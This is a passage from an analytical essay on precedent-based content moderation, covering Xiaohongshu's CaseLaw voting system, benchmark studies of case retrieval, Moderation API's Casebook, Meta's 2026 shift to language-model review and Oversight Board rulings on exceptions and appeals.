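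Disagreement of this kind should affect how much a precedent counts. If a case library stores only the final outcome, a removal that three moderators argued over looks as firm as the removal of obvious spam. The library could record the dispute and give the case less weight, or send similar posts to a senior moderator. Researchers should also report accuracy separately for disputed posts, since these probably include most of the posts that might deserve an exception. A method that matched every easy decision and guessed at the rest would still have a high overall score.

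### Reasons and exceptions

The reviewers in Chen and Zhang's experiment recorded which past cases applied, but not why. Suppose the private account's video comes down because the reviewer marked four removals as applicable and ignored the news agency's video. The account's owner could point out that the agency's video was similar, but would not know whether the reviewer ignored it because of the missing caption, the size of the outlet or an oversight.

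Past decisions often lack reasons too. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments (about 16 percent) came with a reason the researchers could interpret. A case library built from such records would mostly contain outcomes without reasons.

A more basic limit is that none of the tasks singled out posts that broke a rule but deserved to stay up. A Reddit moderator may have kept a comment because it broke no rule or because the moderator decided to tolerate it, and the experiment treats both as the same outcome. The toxicity task is even less relevant to exceptions, because a rating of 4 does not indicate whether the public should see the post anyway. The gains therefore show that binding precedents can help people and a model reproduce a community's ordinary decisions. They may not carry over to exceptions, where there are fewer past cases and the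 closest match by embedding may be an ordinary removal.

A test of exceptions would start with posts that everyone agrees broke a rule. Specialists would already have left some up and removed others, and given their reasons. Reviewers and models would then judge new posts under four conditions: with the rules alone, with cases they may ignore, with binding cases, and with binding cases that include the reasons. Some new posts would match an earlier exception in every important respect, and others would differ in one, such as a caption praising the gunman. Good reviewers would apply the exception only to the matching posts. Chen and Zhang's vote count could easily fail on the others, because changing only the caption may not change which cases are retrieved, and those cases favor leaving the post up.

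## Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw: moderation by a vote of past cases

Chen and Zhang's method needs a person or a language model to judge which past cases apply to a new post. CaseLaw does this by arithmetic. Four researchers at Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), a Chinese platform for sharing pictures and videos, described the system in *Case as Judge* in November 2026.

The researchers wanted consistent decisions without having to retrain a model when the policy changes. A language model may give different answers when it reads the same post and policy twice, while a trained classifier is consistent but needs that retraining. The researchers assumed that a post's meaning stays fixed while the policy changes, so they kept the policy out of CaseLaw's models. The policy exists only in the library of past cases, and moderators change it mainly by relabeling those cases.

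### How the vote works

A model called NoteCap first turns each post into five fields. It usually quotes six to eight passages that may matter for moderation, and adds a summary of the main claim, a topic, a subtopic and a type of expression, such as a complaint. Other software extracts the text in pictures and transcribes any speech. The researchers included quotations because a summary can omit the phrase that makes a post hostile. They trained NoteCap on 100,000 posts and then froze its weights.

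A second model turns the fields into an embedding, and a search finds the 16 cases with the closest embeddings. Each case in the library has a label, a written rationale and its own similarity threshold. For case *i*, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be its cosine similarity to the new post, *τ<sub>i</sub>* its threshold and *y<sub>i</sub>* its label. The number of votes for a label *L* is:

*n*(*L*) = the number of retrieved cases with *y<sub>i</sub>* = *L* and *s<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *τ<sub>i</sub>*

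The post gets the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, it gets the one whose voting cases are more similar to the post on average. If no case reaches its threshold, a person reviews the post. This is better than Chen and Zhang's method, which lets the closest case decide anyway. But in CaseLaw, a single qualifying case is enough to decide a post's label, even if the other 15 miss their thresholds.

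A case's threshold sets how broadly it applies as a precedent, much as a court states the scope of a ruling. A case with a high threshold is a narrow precedent because it counts only for posts that closely resemble it. The researchers tried several values for each threshold on a separate set of posts and chose one that caught violations without flagging too many safe posts. Cases with only implicit hostility got higher thresholds. The breadth of each precedent therefore depends on past error rates and requires no stated reason.

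### An example with five cases

Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend hid his debts from her, and advises other women to ask about money before they marry. To keep the example short, the search returns five cases instead of 16. The cases and numbers are invented, but the labels come from the researchers' four risk levels (safe, low, medium and high).

| Case | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
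|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a wife says her husband hid gambling debts | Medium | 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes |
| B: a sarcastic joke about men as bad investments | High | 0.89 | 0.93 | No |
| C: a claim that most men lie about money | Medium | 0.86 | 0.82 | Yes |
| D: advice on discussing debts before marriage | Safe | 0.84 | 0.78 | Yes |
| E: a couple explain how they paid off a debt | Safe | 0.79 | 0.75 | Yes |

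Case B is the second most similar but does not count, because its similarity is below its threshold. Medium and safe have two votes each. The medium cases are more similar on average (0.88, versus 0.815 for the safe ones), so the post gets the medium label.

If Xiaohongshu later decides to tolerate factual complaints about one person, moderators relabel case A as safe but keep C's label, because C is about men in general. The same post now gets three votes for safe and one for medium, so it passes, even though the models and the similarities haven't changed.

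### Fifty thousand posts and a change of policy

The researchers used 50,000 public posts about hostility between men and women to test CaseLaw. Twenty experienced moderators assigned the risk levels. In each of five rounds, a second check of a random tenth of the labels had to show more than 95 percent agreement. The researchers put 40,000 posts in the library, used 5,000 to set the thresholds and kept 5,000 for the test.

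They then simulated a policy change, which gave 10,000 of the 50,000 posts a new label. The change consisted of four written exceptions:

- Emotion without hostility, such as regret over a lost relationship.
- Constructive views, such as advice on how couples can solve problems.
- Legal or safety information, provided it does not refer to real events or public controversies.
- Factual discussion of one individual that does not generalise to men or women.

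This makes the test more relevant to exceptions than Chen and Zhang's, but it still covers only written exceptions. Allowances would be harder to simulate.

The researchers compared CaseLaw with five alternatives. One language model had the policy but no examples, and another had examples that kept their old labels after the policy changed. A third was fine-tuned, or trained further on the task. The other two were Class-RAG, which combines a fine-tuned model with retrieved examples, and Llama Guard, a general safety model from Meta. Precision is the share of posts given a label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of posts deserving a label that received it. The table averages each measure over the four risk levels.

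| System | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Examples with old labels | 64.9% | 64.9% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% | 58.8% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| Policy without examples | 49.8% | 49.8% | 45.9% | 46.1% |

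CaseLaw was already the best system, and its average scores fell only one or two points after the change, while Class-RAG's fell about 13. But CaseLaw's recall for high-risk posts, where mistakes may matter most to the platform, fell from 90.1 to 83.8 percent. Its recall for safe posts stayed at 88 percent, so about one safe post in eight got a risk label or went to a person.

The comparison after the change probably makes CaseLaw look better than it is. Its library got the correct new labels, which would be about 8,000 relabelled cases if the change affected the library at the same rate as the whole set. The system with old labels got none by design. *Case as Judge* does not say whether the researchers updated Class-RAG's library or retrained the fine-tuned model. If they did neither, the results show that new labels help, but tell us less about whether voting is a good way to use them.

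A real platform would also have to find the cases to relabel. The researchers suggest searching by keyword and by similarity to some example posts, then having moderators check the results. Any case the moderators miss will still count in votes with its label from the old policy.

There is no separate score for the relabelled posts either. The change left four-fifths of the labels unchanged, so a system could score well overall while handling the exceptions badly. The most informative number would be how often CaseLaw allowed the posts that the four exceptions covered.

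### What the library needs

Some of CaseLaw's accuracy comes from NoteCap rather than the voting. On a smaller set of 2,000 posts, embedding the raw text gave 66 percent precision and 69 percent recall for safe posts. Embedding a summary gave 73 and 75 percent, and embedding NoteCap's fields gave 86 and 88 percent. A platform that copied the vote but embedded raw text or summaries should expect much worse results.

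The library also has to be large. CaseLaw's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64 percent with 1,000 cases, 72 percent with 5,000, and 84 percent with 40,000. This is a problem for rare exceptions. Meta, for example, documented only 213 newsworthiness allowances in four years.

Balancing the number of cases per label matters even more for exceptions. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall for the label CaseLaw recognised least well fell from 77 to 51 percent. Meta's records of graphic content are far more lopsided. A platform would have to leave most of its removals out of the library, or they would outvote the exceptions by number alone.

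Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. The F1 score fell from 84 to 70 percent when three-quarters of the cases had a near-copy in the library. Storing fifty copies of a viral picture gives one decision up to 16 votes, and if that decision was wrong, the error spreads much as it did with the Colombian police cartoon.

### Whether Xiaohongshu uses it

*Case as Judge* refers to findings from the "practical application" of CaseLaw and to cases that arise "during online operation", so Xiaohongshu may be using the system in some form. But the paper gives no launch date, number of posts handled or results from live moderation. All its figures come from collections of existing posts, including a public set of harmful prompts and comments from three Reddit communities, where CaseLaw also beat the alternatives.

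The paper also defines a measure of how many posts the system settles without human review, but gives no value for it. Whether CaseLaw is practical depends on this number. A large platform might easily review 2 percent of its posts by hand, but reviewing 20 percent could require thousands of staff.

### Checking the votes

CaseLaw is very consistent when it is run repeatedly on the same post. The researchers ran NoteCap and three general language models five times each on 5,000 posts. With NoteCap, the five closest cases never changed between runs. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the three general models, they changed for 12 percent of safe posts and 8 percent of the others.

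Repeatability does not guarantee consistency between similar posts. If two women described the same experience in different words, one post could reach a threshold that the other just misses. The researchers did not test pairs of posts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as whether the writer complains about a boyfriend or a husband.

CaseLaw would be easier to audit than a language model, which may cite cases that did not influence its decision. CaseLaw's decision comes from a vote of the cases it cites, and anyone with the similarities, thresholds and labels can repeat the count.

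The vote ignores the stored rationales, which makes them less useful than they look. In the invented example, the rationale for case A might have been that the wife called all husbands liars at the end of her post. That reason does not apply to the new post, but case A would still count as a vote against it if the two posts were similar enough. A court would decline to follow case A because of this difference, but CaseLaw can exclude it only if the difference happens to lower the similarity below the threshold. The rationales could therefore mislead an auditor about why the post got its label.

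Users would struggle to contest a decision. The paper describes no appeal and no notice telling them which cases counted. If the woman in the example knew about cases A and C, she could argue that C attacked men in general and that she had written about one man. Even if she won and her post were added to the library, it would contribute only one vote to later decisions. Moderators would also have to relabel A to reliably change the outcome for the next person.

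CaseLaw makes policy easy to change, which is both its main attraction and its main danger. Xiaohongshu could relabel a few hundred cases overnight and change what people may say without altering its public rules. When a company changes a written policy, or even a prompt, someone can compare the old and new versions, but nobody can read 40,000 cases to discover that complaints about one person are now acceptable.

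Relabelling also differs from overruling. When a court overrules a decision, the old result stays on the record and the new judgment explains the change. The researchers keep earlier versions of labels and lists of the cases that each policy change affected, so an auditor inside the company could reconstruct the changes. Outsiders could not, and the paper does not mention restoring posts that the old labels had caught. Xiaohongshu could fix part of this by publishing a written description of each change. The four exceptions in the test fit in a short list, so the method does not technically require secrecy.

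### Whose policy the cases enforce

High accuracy in these tests means agreement with labels that content-safety experts and moderators assigned under a platform's policy. It does not show that the policy is fair, which on this subject is a political question.

The Chinese term for hostility between men and women, *xingbie duili*, is often translated as "gender antagonism". In *Constructing Gender Antagonism*, Guan and Shang (2026) argue that the term is loaded because it implies that men and women are equally matched opponents. They find that Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, and the state increasingly direct it at women who criticise marriage or traditional roles. Guan and Shang write from a declared feminist standpoint, and they studied Weibo rather than Xiaohongshu. In one of their examples, a user commenting on news of a car accident asked why the report had hidden the driver's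 sex again now that the driver was a man. Weibo called this "intentionally provoking gender antagonism". If that decision were stored as a case, it would count against later complaints about biased reporting.

Weibo removed about 640,000 posts for gender antagonism in 2025. It also lets panels of users vote on disputed posts, and these votes suggest that the category is hard to apply. One panel voted 333 to 173 to condemn the remark that good men are like ghosts, which everyone believes in and nobody has seen. In another case, 92 percent of the panel saw nothing wrong with a post asking why the law treats violence as less serious when it happens within a family. Only the first post attacks men in general, which could explain the different outcomes but not the ruling on the car accident. Weibo gives no reasons for most of the panels' decisions.

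The state also puts pressure on Xiaohongshu. In September 2025 China's internet regulator ordered "warnings and strict punishment" for people responsible for the platform's content, according to Dawn's *China says imposed punishment on popular social media app Xiaohongshu over content* (2025). Later that month it began a two-month campaign against negative sentiments. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) reported that a widely shared list of the posts at risk included women's hostility towards "cheating scumbag men" and men's towards "materialistic women". A February 2026 campaign targeted posts that incite gender conflict or oppose marriage and having children, according to Chinascope's *Beijing Launches Campaign to Boost Birth Rates by Censoring Anti-Marriage Content Online*. The CaseLaw researchers do not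 connect their system to these campaigns, but a tool that changes policy within hours, without a public announcement, would suit a company that has to respond to them.

The third exception in the CaseLaw test covers legal information about domestic violence, but only if it does not mention real events or public controversies. Under Meta's newsworthiness allowance, a connection to a current public debate is a reason to keep a post up, while under this exception it is a reason to deny protection. A woman who explained the law after a notorious assault might therefore get opposite results from the two companies, even if they used identical software and applied their precedents with equal accuracy.

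### What cases add to written rules

CaseLaw decides without a written policy, so its tests cannot show whether the policy text would have helped. Mazzoni and Failla's October 2026 benchmark varied the rules and the cases separately, so it can show whether policy text helps. The next table shows how often their two systems, Jev and Laya, correctly identified the specific rule a post broke or that it broke none. Both systems had the full list of rules, and the table compares their results without and with the five most similar past cases.

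| Posts | System | Rules only | Rules and five cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | Jev | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Six large Reddit communities | Laya | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test | Jev | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Wider Reddit test | Laya | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | Jev | 29.4% | 51.6% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | Laya | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev's gains are too large to be chance. Even the smallest, on the wider Reddit test, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 6.0 points. With the cases, Jev named the broken rule in 62 percent of violations in the six communities, up from 37 percent without them, and still cleared about 68 percent of harmless comments. The cases therefore helped it recognise violations without making it much stricter overall.

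The scores are still low. Half of the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a system that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50 percent. On the wider test, Jev scored below that with the rules alone and only slightly above it with the cases. It also wrongly flagged 37 percent of the harmless comments in that test, so no community could sensibly use it unsupervised.

Laya often flagged more posts when it was given cases. Mazzoni and Failla also asked both systems whether posts were offensive, without giving them a written policy. Adding five cases raised the share that Laya flagged from 34 to 74 percent on a set of tweets, and from 61 to 97 percent on another set of social media posts.

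To check whether this reflected better judgement, they measured AUROC, the probability that a system scores a random offensive post higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would produce 0.5. Laya's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.70 on the tweets and from 0.60 to 0.52 on the other posts. Jev's rose from 0.79 to 0.82 on the tweets and from 0.749 to 0.755 on the other posts.

A platform that looked only at F1 could have missed the problem. On the second set, Laya's accuracy fell from 56 to 43 percent, but its F1 rose from 57 to 59 percent because a system that flags almost everything also catches almost every offensive post. Cases did help Laya on Bluesky posts, where its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.66 when it had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". So a platform cannot assume that precedents will help a given model, or that precedents that help it on one kind of post will help it on another.

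The benchmark also offers some support for CaseLaw's decision to leave out the written policy. When Jev had the cases and could choose only among the rules in them, adding descriptions of those rules did not help. Its score went from 50.9 to 50.8 percent on the Facebook posts, from 72.5 to 71.1 in the six communities and from 58.3 to 58.2 on the wider Reddit test. Dropping the written policy would still be a mistake, even if accuracy did not suffer, because users need it to know what they may post and moderators need it to decide how to label a case.

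Mazzoni and Failla warn that relying on past cases can reproduce old inconsistency and bias. Recording where a precedent came from makes such bias easier to see but does not remove it.

Like CaseLaw, Jev could send difficult posts to a person, in its case when it reports low confidence in its choice. Jev was at least 80 percent confident about 72 percent of the Bluesky posts, and right about 94 percent of those. In the wider Reddit test, it was that confident about 41 percent of comments, and right about only 68 percent of those. A platform would need to set the confidence cut-off separately for each policy and keep checking it against people's decisions.

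### Only people set precedent

Xiaohongshu's researchers propose adding CaseLaw's own decisions to its library. The system would store posts from live moderation in a separate log with their labels. Moderators would then check a sample, and the whole batch could join the library if they agreed with at least 95 percent of the sampled labels. A batch of 10,000 posts could pass with about 500 wrong labels. The vote will usually correct for scattered errors, but if the errors concentrate on one kind of post, the mislabeled cases can outvote the correct ones, and the next batch will contain more of the same mistakes.

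Moderation API, a company that sells moderation software, takes a stricter approach. The company writes in the documentation for *Casebook*, its precedent system, that "only humans set precedent". When a reviewer allows or rejects a post, the decision becomes a case, but an automated decision never does. Customers can also add or import cases. Each case records who made the decision, when, and how many later posts it has been used to decide, so customers can check the most influential decisions first.

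This rule prevents the software from using its own output as evidence, but human mistakes can still spread, because a hurried click on "reject" becomes a precedent just as a careful decision does. The rule would not have kept the Colombian cartoon out of Meta's matching bank.

The casebook has other safeguards that CaseLaw lacks. According to Moderation API's *How the casebook rules*, a case counts only for posts with the same kind of flag. If a reviewer rejected a post as spam, that decision cannot count against a similar post that nothing has flagged as spam. This is a crude check that the old reason still applies, and when it doesn't, the post goes to a person. The software also makes no decision when there are too few close cases. If reviewers have made opposite decisions about similar posts, it applies neither until someone resolves the disagreement, whereas CaseLaw would count the votes.

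The vendor describes these safeguards but gives no figures on how well they work. One safeguard also makes the casebook less suitable for exceptions. The vendor says the software is quick to learn decisions that are stricter than the customer's policy, but "deliberately slow to allow" content that the policy has strongly flagged. This caution is sensible for scams, but it means the casebook would need more evidence to extend the news agency's allowance to the private account's video than to extend a removal.

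## Meta's handover of review to language models in 2026

During 2026, Meta gave much of its reviewers' work to new moderation models. It trained these models on decisions that people had made, so nobody can look up which decisions led to a given result. Moderation API also relies on human decisions, because only people can set its precedents, but its customers can look up each one.

### Faster than announced

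Meta was already testing language models for moderation in May 2025. According to *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026), Meta reported then that the models did better than people in some policy areas, and it was using them to take posts out of review queues.

*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) announced on March 19 that the company would introduce "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these systems used large language models. Meta planned to rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. It promised that experts would still make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and about reports to the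 police.

The change came sooner than "the next few years" suggested. In May Meta cut 8,000 jobs, some in teams that deal with harmful content, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. By late June, language models were handling half of all review requests that would otherwise have gone to people, and Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Some coverage exaggerated the plan. In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) took it to mean that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads.

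The Financial Times' sources said Meta was mainly trying to save money, possibly billions of dollars, to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said the models made better decisions.

### Meta's figures and its employees' account

As evidence, Meta reports that the new systems make, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers when enforcing its rules and find 10 percent more violations. Both figures are relative. If reviewers got 10 of every 100 decisions wrong, the systems would get 8.7 wrong, but if reviewers got 30 wrong, the systems would get about 26 wrong.

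The average also does not show how results differed between policies. In March, Meta said its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If the later average includes results like these, the models must have improved much less on some other policies and may have done worse than people on a few.

Employees who spoke to the Guardian in November thought the models did worse where context matters. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) recounts their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some moderation teams had half their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said even people who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach anyone who could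 help, "especially if it's a highly nuanced case".

These employees can see things that outsiders can't, but a few interviews don't show how often the models make mistakes. Meta's figures and the employees' accounts could both be right, since a system can get better at handling millions of scams while getting worse at judging satire in Turkish.

Other evidence of harm is hard to connect to the new models. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But it counts only the takedowns it learns of, and its figures don't show whether language models, older software or people made the decisions.

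The New York Times found users whose accounts were banned and whose appeals failed. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected their appeal after a week and told them, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defence of the language models, but it does not explain why the appeals failed to correct the mistakes.

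### Fifty exceptions in a million decisions

Meta documented only 44 allowances in the year to June 2025, so few that one could learn almost nothing about them from even a perfectly accurate average.

Suppose Meta compares human reviewers with a model on a million decisions. In fifty of them, the post breaks a rule but deserves an exception, and the right decision is to pass it to specialists. The human reviewers make 100,000 mistakes in total, including 20 on those fifty posts. These numbers are invented, except for the 13 percent.

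| Reviewer | Mistakes on ordinary posts | Mistakes on the 50 exceptions | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99,980 | 20 | 100,000 | |
| Model that gets every exception right | 86,980 | 0 | 86,980 | 13.02% |
| Model that gets every exception wrong | 86,980 | 50 | 87,030 | 12.97% |

Meta could truthfully announce a 13 percent improvement for either model, and it would be unlikely to discover the difference between them by checking a random sample. A sample of 10,000 decisions would contain none of the fifty exceptions about 61 percent of the time. Actual allowances are a much smaller share of decisions than in this example, so a sample of that size would miss them even more often.

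The results also depend on what the testers count as a mistake. A post that needs an allowance does break a rule. If the testers compare each decision with the written rules alone, they will count it as correct when a model removes the news agency's video of the politician's shooting, and they will count the video as a genuine violation. Finding 10 percent more violations may therefore mean removing more newsworthy posts, including some that used to stay up only because nobody had noticed that they broke a rule.

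Meta could test its models separately on posts that specialists have already ruled on, but it would need many such posts. If a model handled 40 of 50 correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent.

### Who notices a newsworthy post

Meta's promise to leave the most complex decisions to people helps only if something identifies which decisions are complex. Reviewers were supposed to flag posts that might qualify for an allowance, but the Oversight Board found in the Mexican case that they had neither the instructions nor the power to do so. Replacing them may therefore remove less protection than it seems to, though a reviewer who recognised a famous photograph could at least mention it to a supervisor.

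In its March announcement, Meta says that the Community Standards are not changing, and does not mention newsworthiness. It gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work better suited to technology. Watching violent footage all day harms people, so there is good reason to automate this work. But many of Meta's known allowances were for footage of war and of abuse by police or soldiers. The video from Sudan would have looked like routine gore to anyone who did not know about the coup.

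The remaining routes to a specialist depend heavily on who the user is. In an October statement about elections, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) criticised the removal of an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, and could not tell why cross-check had not covered the account. They also said that Meta should have escalated its restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, to expert reviewers. They didn't say whether language models were involved in either case. If Meta's safeguards can miss a sitting president during an election, an ordinary user's video of a shooting has little chance of reaching a specialist.

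A language model could be better than a hurried reviewer at spotting such posts. It can read the caption in almost any language, and software could give it the day's news. Before removing any post, Meta could also have the model assess whether the public might have a strong interest in seeing it.

The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Meta removed 90.7 million pieces of graphic content in the first nine months of 2021. If a model had wrongly marked 1 percent of them as possibly newsworthy, specialists would have received about 907,000 posts and might have found a few dozen that deserved an allowance. Meta would have to group copies of the same footage and rank the rest, perhaps by how closely each post matched the reasons for an earlier allowance. A case library would be useful for this ranking, even if people still made every final decision.

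### Precedents inside the model

According to heise, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also reports that the models learned from past human decisions, without limiting them to appeals. Meta first used Google's Gemini, then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

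In this kind of training, the model reads an old post and predicts what the reviewer decided. Software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the reviewer's actual decision more likely. After many adjustments, the model tends to give new posts the outcomes that reviewers gave to similar old ones. Past decisions therefore influence later ones, as precedents do, but only through their combined effect on the weights.

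Suppose the training data included the decision on the news agency's video, and the model now removes the private account's video of the same shooting. The account's owner can't cite the earlier decision because she can't know it was in the training data. Meta would find it hard to tell her whether that decision affected the removal. To be sure, Meta would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the outcome changed.

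The owner also can't show how her post differs from the decisions that counted against it, and Meta can't overrule one of those decisions by deleting it. When Meta took the Colombian police cartoon out of its matching bank, the bank stopped removing copies. A trained model has no separate entry for the cartoon that Meta could delete. Meta could train the model further or give it an instruction about the cartoon, but it would then have to check that this had not changed other decisions.

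Schauer would probably say that the model learns from past decisions without following precedent, much as he learned from experience how long to boil an egg. Those decisions can still constrain users more strictly than precedent does in court, where a lawyer can argue that the earlier case was wrong or different from the current one.

Appeal decisions have an advantage as training data because a second reviewer has looked at each post. Nearly all the appeals over the cartoon succeeded, so a model trained on them would mostly learn to leave it up. But a model could learn the wrong lesson about allowances from appeals. If ordinary reviewers could not grant allowances, they had to uphold the removal of newsworthy posts that broke a rule. The training data would label these removals correct, so even a model that matched the reviewers perfectly would remove posts that a specialist might have restored.

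Old decisions may also reflect old rules. Meta relaxed its hate speech policy in January 2025, cutting it from about 1,600 words to 1,300. Any earlier decisions in the training data could teach a model to remove posts that Meta now allows. Meta has trained models on the text of the Community Standards, which should help, but it may conflict with the old decisions. Meta could test which has more influence by giving the models posts that were forbidden in 2024 and are allowed now.

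RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) points out that, in the longer term, giving up human moderation deprives Meta of the source of the decisions its models learn from, while language and politics keep changing. Meta could train new models on the old models' decisions, but this would repeat their mistakes. If specialists keep deciding the hardest cases, Meta will still have some new human decisions, and the reasons for them would be worth recording.

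### Rules by the millions

Keydar and colleagues, who work in law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that language models change what kind of law a platform has. They first distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, since the lawmaker has decided in advance what counts as too fast. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, which leaves much of that decision to the police officer or judge. Rules make decisions easier to predict and check, while standards let the officer or judge take account of fog or an empty road.

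Facebook's written policy on hate speech has become much more like a set of rules. It grew from about 50 words in 2011 to more than thirty times that length by the end of 2024, with definitions, lists of forbidden comparisons and specific exceptions. But a language model that applies the policy weighs context, tone and implied meaning together, as a judge does with a standard. Keydar and colleagues suggest that the model in effect applies a vast number of tiny rules, each fitted to a particular context. They call this "rules by the millions" and suggest that it is neither a rule nor a standard in the usual sense.

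One of Meta's current exceptions shows how this could happen. The policy allows people to curse at a gender "in the context of a romantic break-up". It does not specify whether that includes a divorce ten years ago or a break-up between two celebrities. A model will still give an answer in each case, and if its answers are consistent, they work as unwritten rules that users can discover only by posting.

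Keydar and colleagues describe a real gap between the published policy and what happens to posts, but they offer little evidence about language models. They studied Facebook's policies and public statements, and did not measure how its models decide. They illustrate the models' discretion with a simplified prompt from online tutorials, which covers violence, illegal activity and hate speech but doesn't define hate speech. Any reviewer would need discretion to apply that prompt, and a model that receives Meta's full policy has much less. Human reviewers also fill gaps in the rules, and the Reddit study found that moderators often fill them differently.

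### Whether millions of rules can treat like cases alike

A moderator can follow very many rules and still treat like cases alike. The ban on nudity treated the Vietnam War photograph like any other picture of a naked child, and a more detailed rule could have distinguished between them. If each of a model's tiny rules depended only on features that matter, such as whether a caption reports a killing or praises it, the model could be fairer than a short written policy.

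Some of those rules may depend on features that shouldn't matter. A model might be stricter with a caption in dialect than with the same caption in standard language, and Keydar and colleagues warn that biases in training data could have this effect on minority communities. A written rule that treated dialects differently would cause a scandal as soon as somebody read it, but the same difference could last for years in a model's weights because it is harder to see there.

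If every small difference between posts can trigger a different rule, any result also becomes too easy to defend. Meta could say that the private account's video and the agency's video fell under different rules. The reason model had the same problem with new factors, but on a much smaller scale.

Once someone has decided which differences between cases may affect a decision, outsiders can test whether a model treats like cases alike without understanding its weights. The shooting video should get the same outcome with twenty neutral captions in different words, languages and dialects, and a different one if a caption praises the gunman. A model that passed thousands of such tests would be consistent in the sense that matters to users, however many rules it contained. A clear published policy would not excuse a model that failed them.

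The switch from Gemini to Muse Spark calls for another test of this kind. Meta can replace a model without changing its Community Standards, yet identical posts may get different outcomes before and after the switch. New judges also affect a court's decisions, but they can read the old judgments. Before switching, Meta could run both models on the same large set of posts, have people examine the differences, and publish how many there were for each policy.

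This would require more openness about automation than Meta has usually wanted. In one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, as Keydar and colleagues recount, Facebook argued that it did not matter whether software or a person had removed the post, and that the Board should "focus on the outcome of enforcement, and not the method".

### The ruling on account bans

The Board paid much more attention to the method in June 2026, when it first ruled on whether Meta had been right to disable an entire account. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review these threats promptly. The journalist had to complain to people she knew at the company, and Meta permanently disabled the account only after a second internal review.

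The Board upheld the ban and found that the threats did not deserve a newsworthiness allowance. One post also compared politicians to autocrats, but the comparison had no apparent connection to current news or debate. In earlier cases, the Board had warned against using the allowance to protect threats by Donald Trump and a Cambodian prime minister. It reasoned that this user had a weaker case for an exception than they did, because the public has a greater interest in hearing from political leaders. The Board also thought his large following counted more against him than for him, because it made his threats more dangerous.

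Many of the more than 750 public comments came from people who had lost their accounts. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human review. The Board called these reports anecdotal but took the problem seriously. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations, so Meta did not have to respond.

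One principle is that companies should tell users what part automation played in reviewing their content or behaviour and in imposing a penalty. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell describes this as telling users "whether and how AI was used". Knowing that a model made the decision would help a user decide what to argue, for instance that the model misread a joke, but it would not reveal which past decisions had shaped the model.

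The Board also held that an appeal is not effective if it runs the decision through "the same automated process, expecting different results with the same inputs". It said companies should let users explain themselves in writing and give priority to human review in "edge cases". The Board did not define an edge case, so this principle has the same weakness as Meta's promise about complex decisions. A company could partly address this by sending an appeal to a person whenever two different models disagree or the user gives a reason that the first review did not consider.

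The most useful proposal for exceptions is a small one from the Board, which suggested that companies explore letting users label their appeals with an exception that might apply, such as "it's news reporting" or "it's satire". The owner of the private account could then ask for an exception without knowing anyone at Meta. Many people would choose the news label whether or not it fitted, so Meta would still have to check the claim. But the labels would produce a record of people who asked for an exception and did not get one, which Meta's published allowances do not include.

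The proposed labels cover exceptions within a policy. For the labels to help with allowances, Meta would have to send some appeals marked as news to the specialists who can grant them, even when the model has high confidence that the post breaks a rule.

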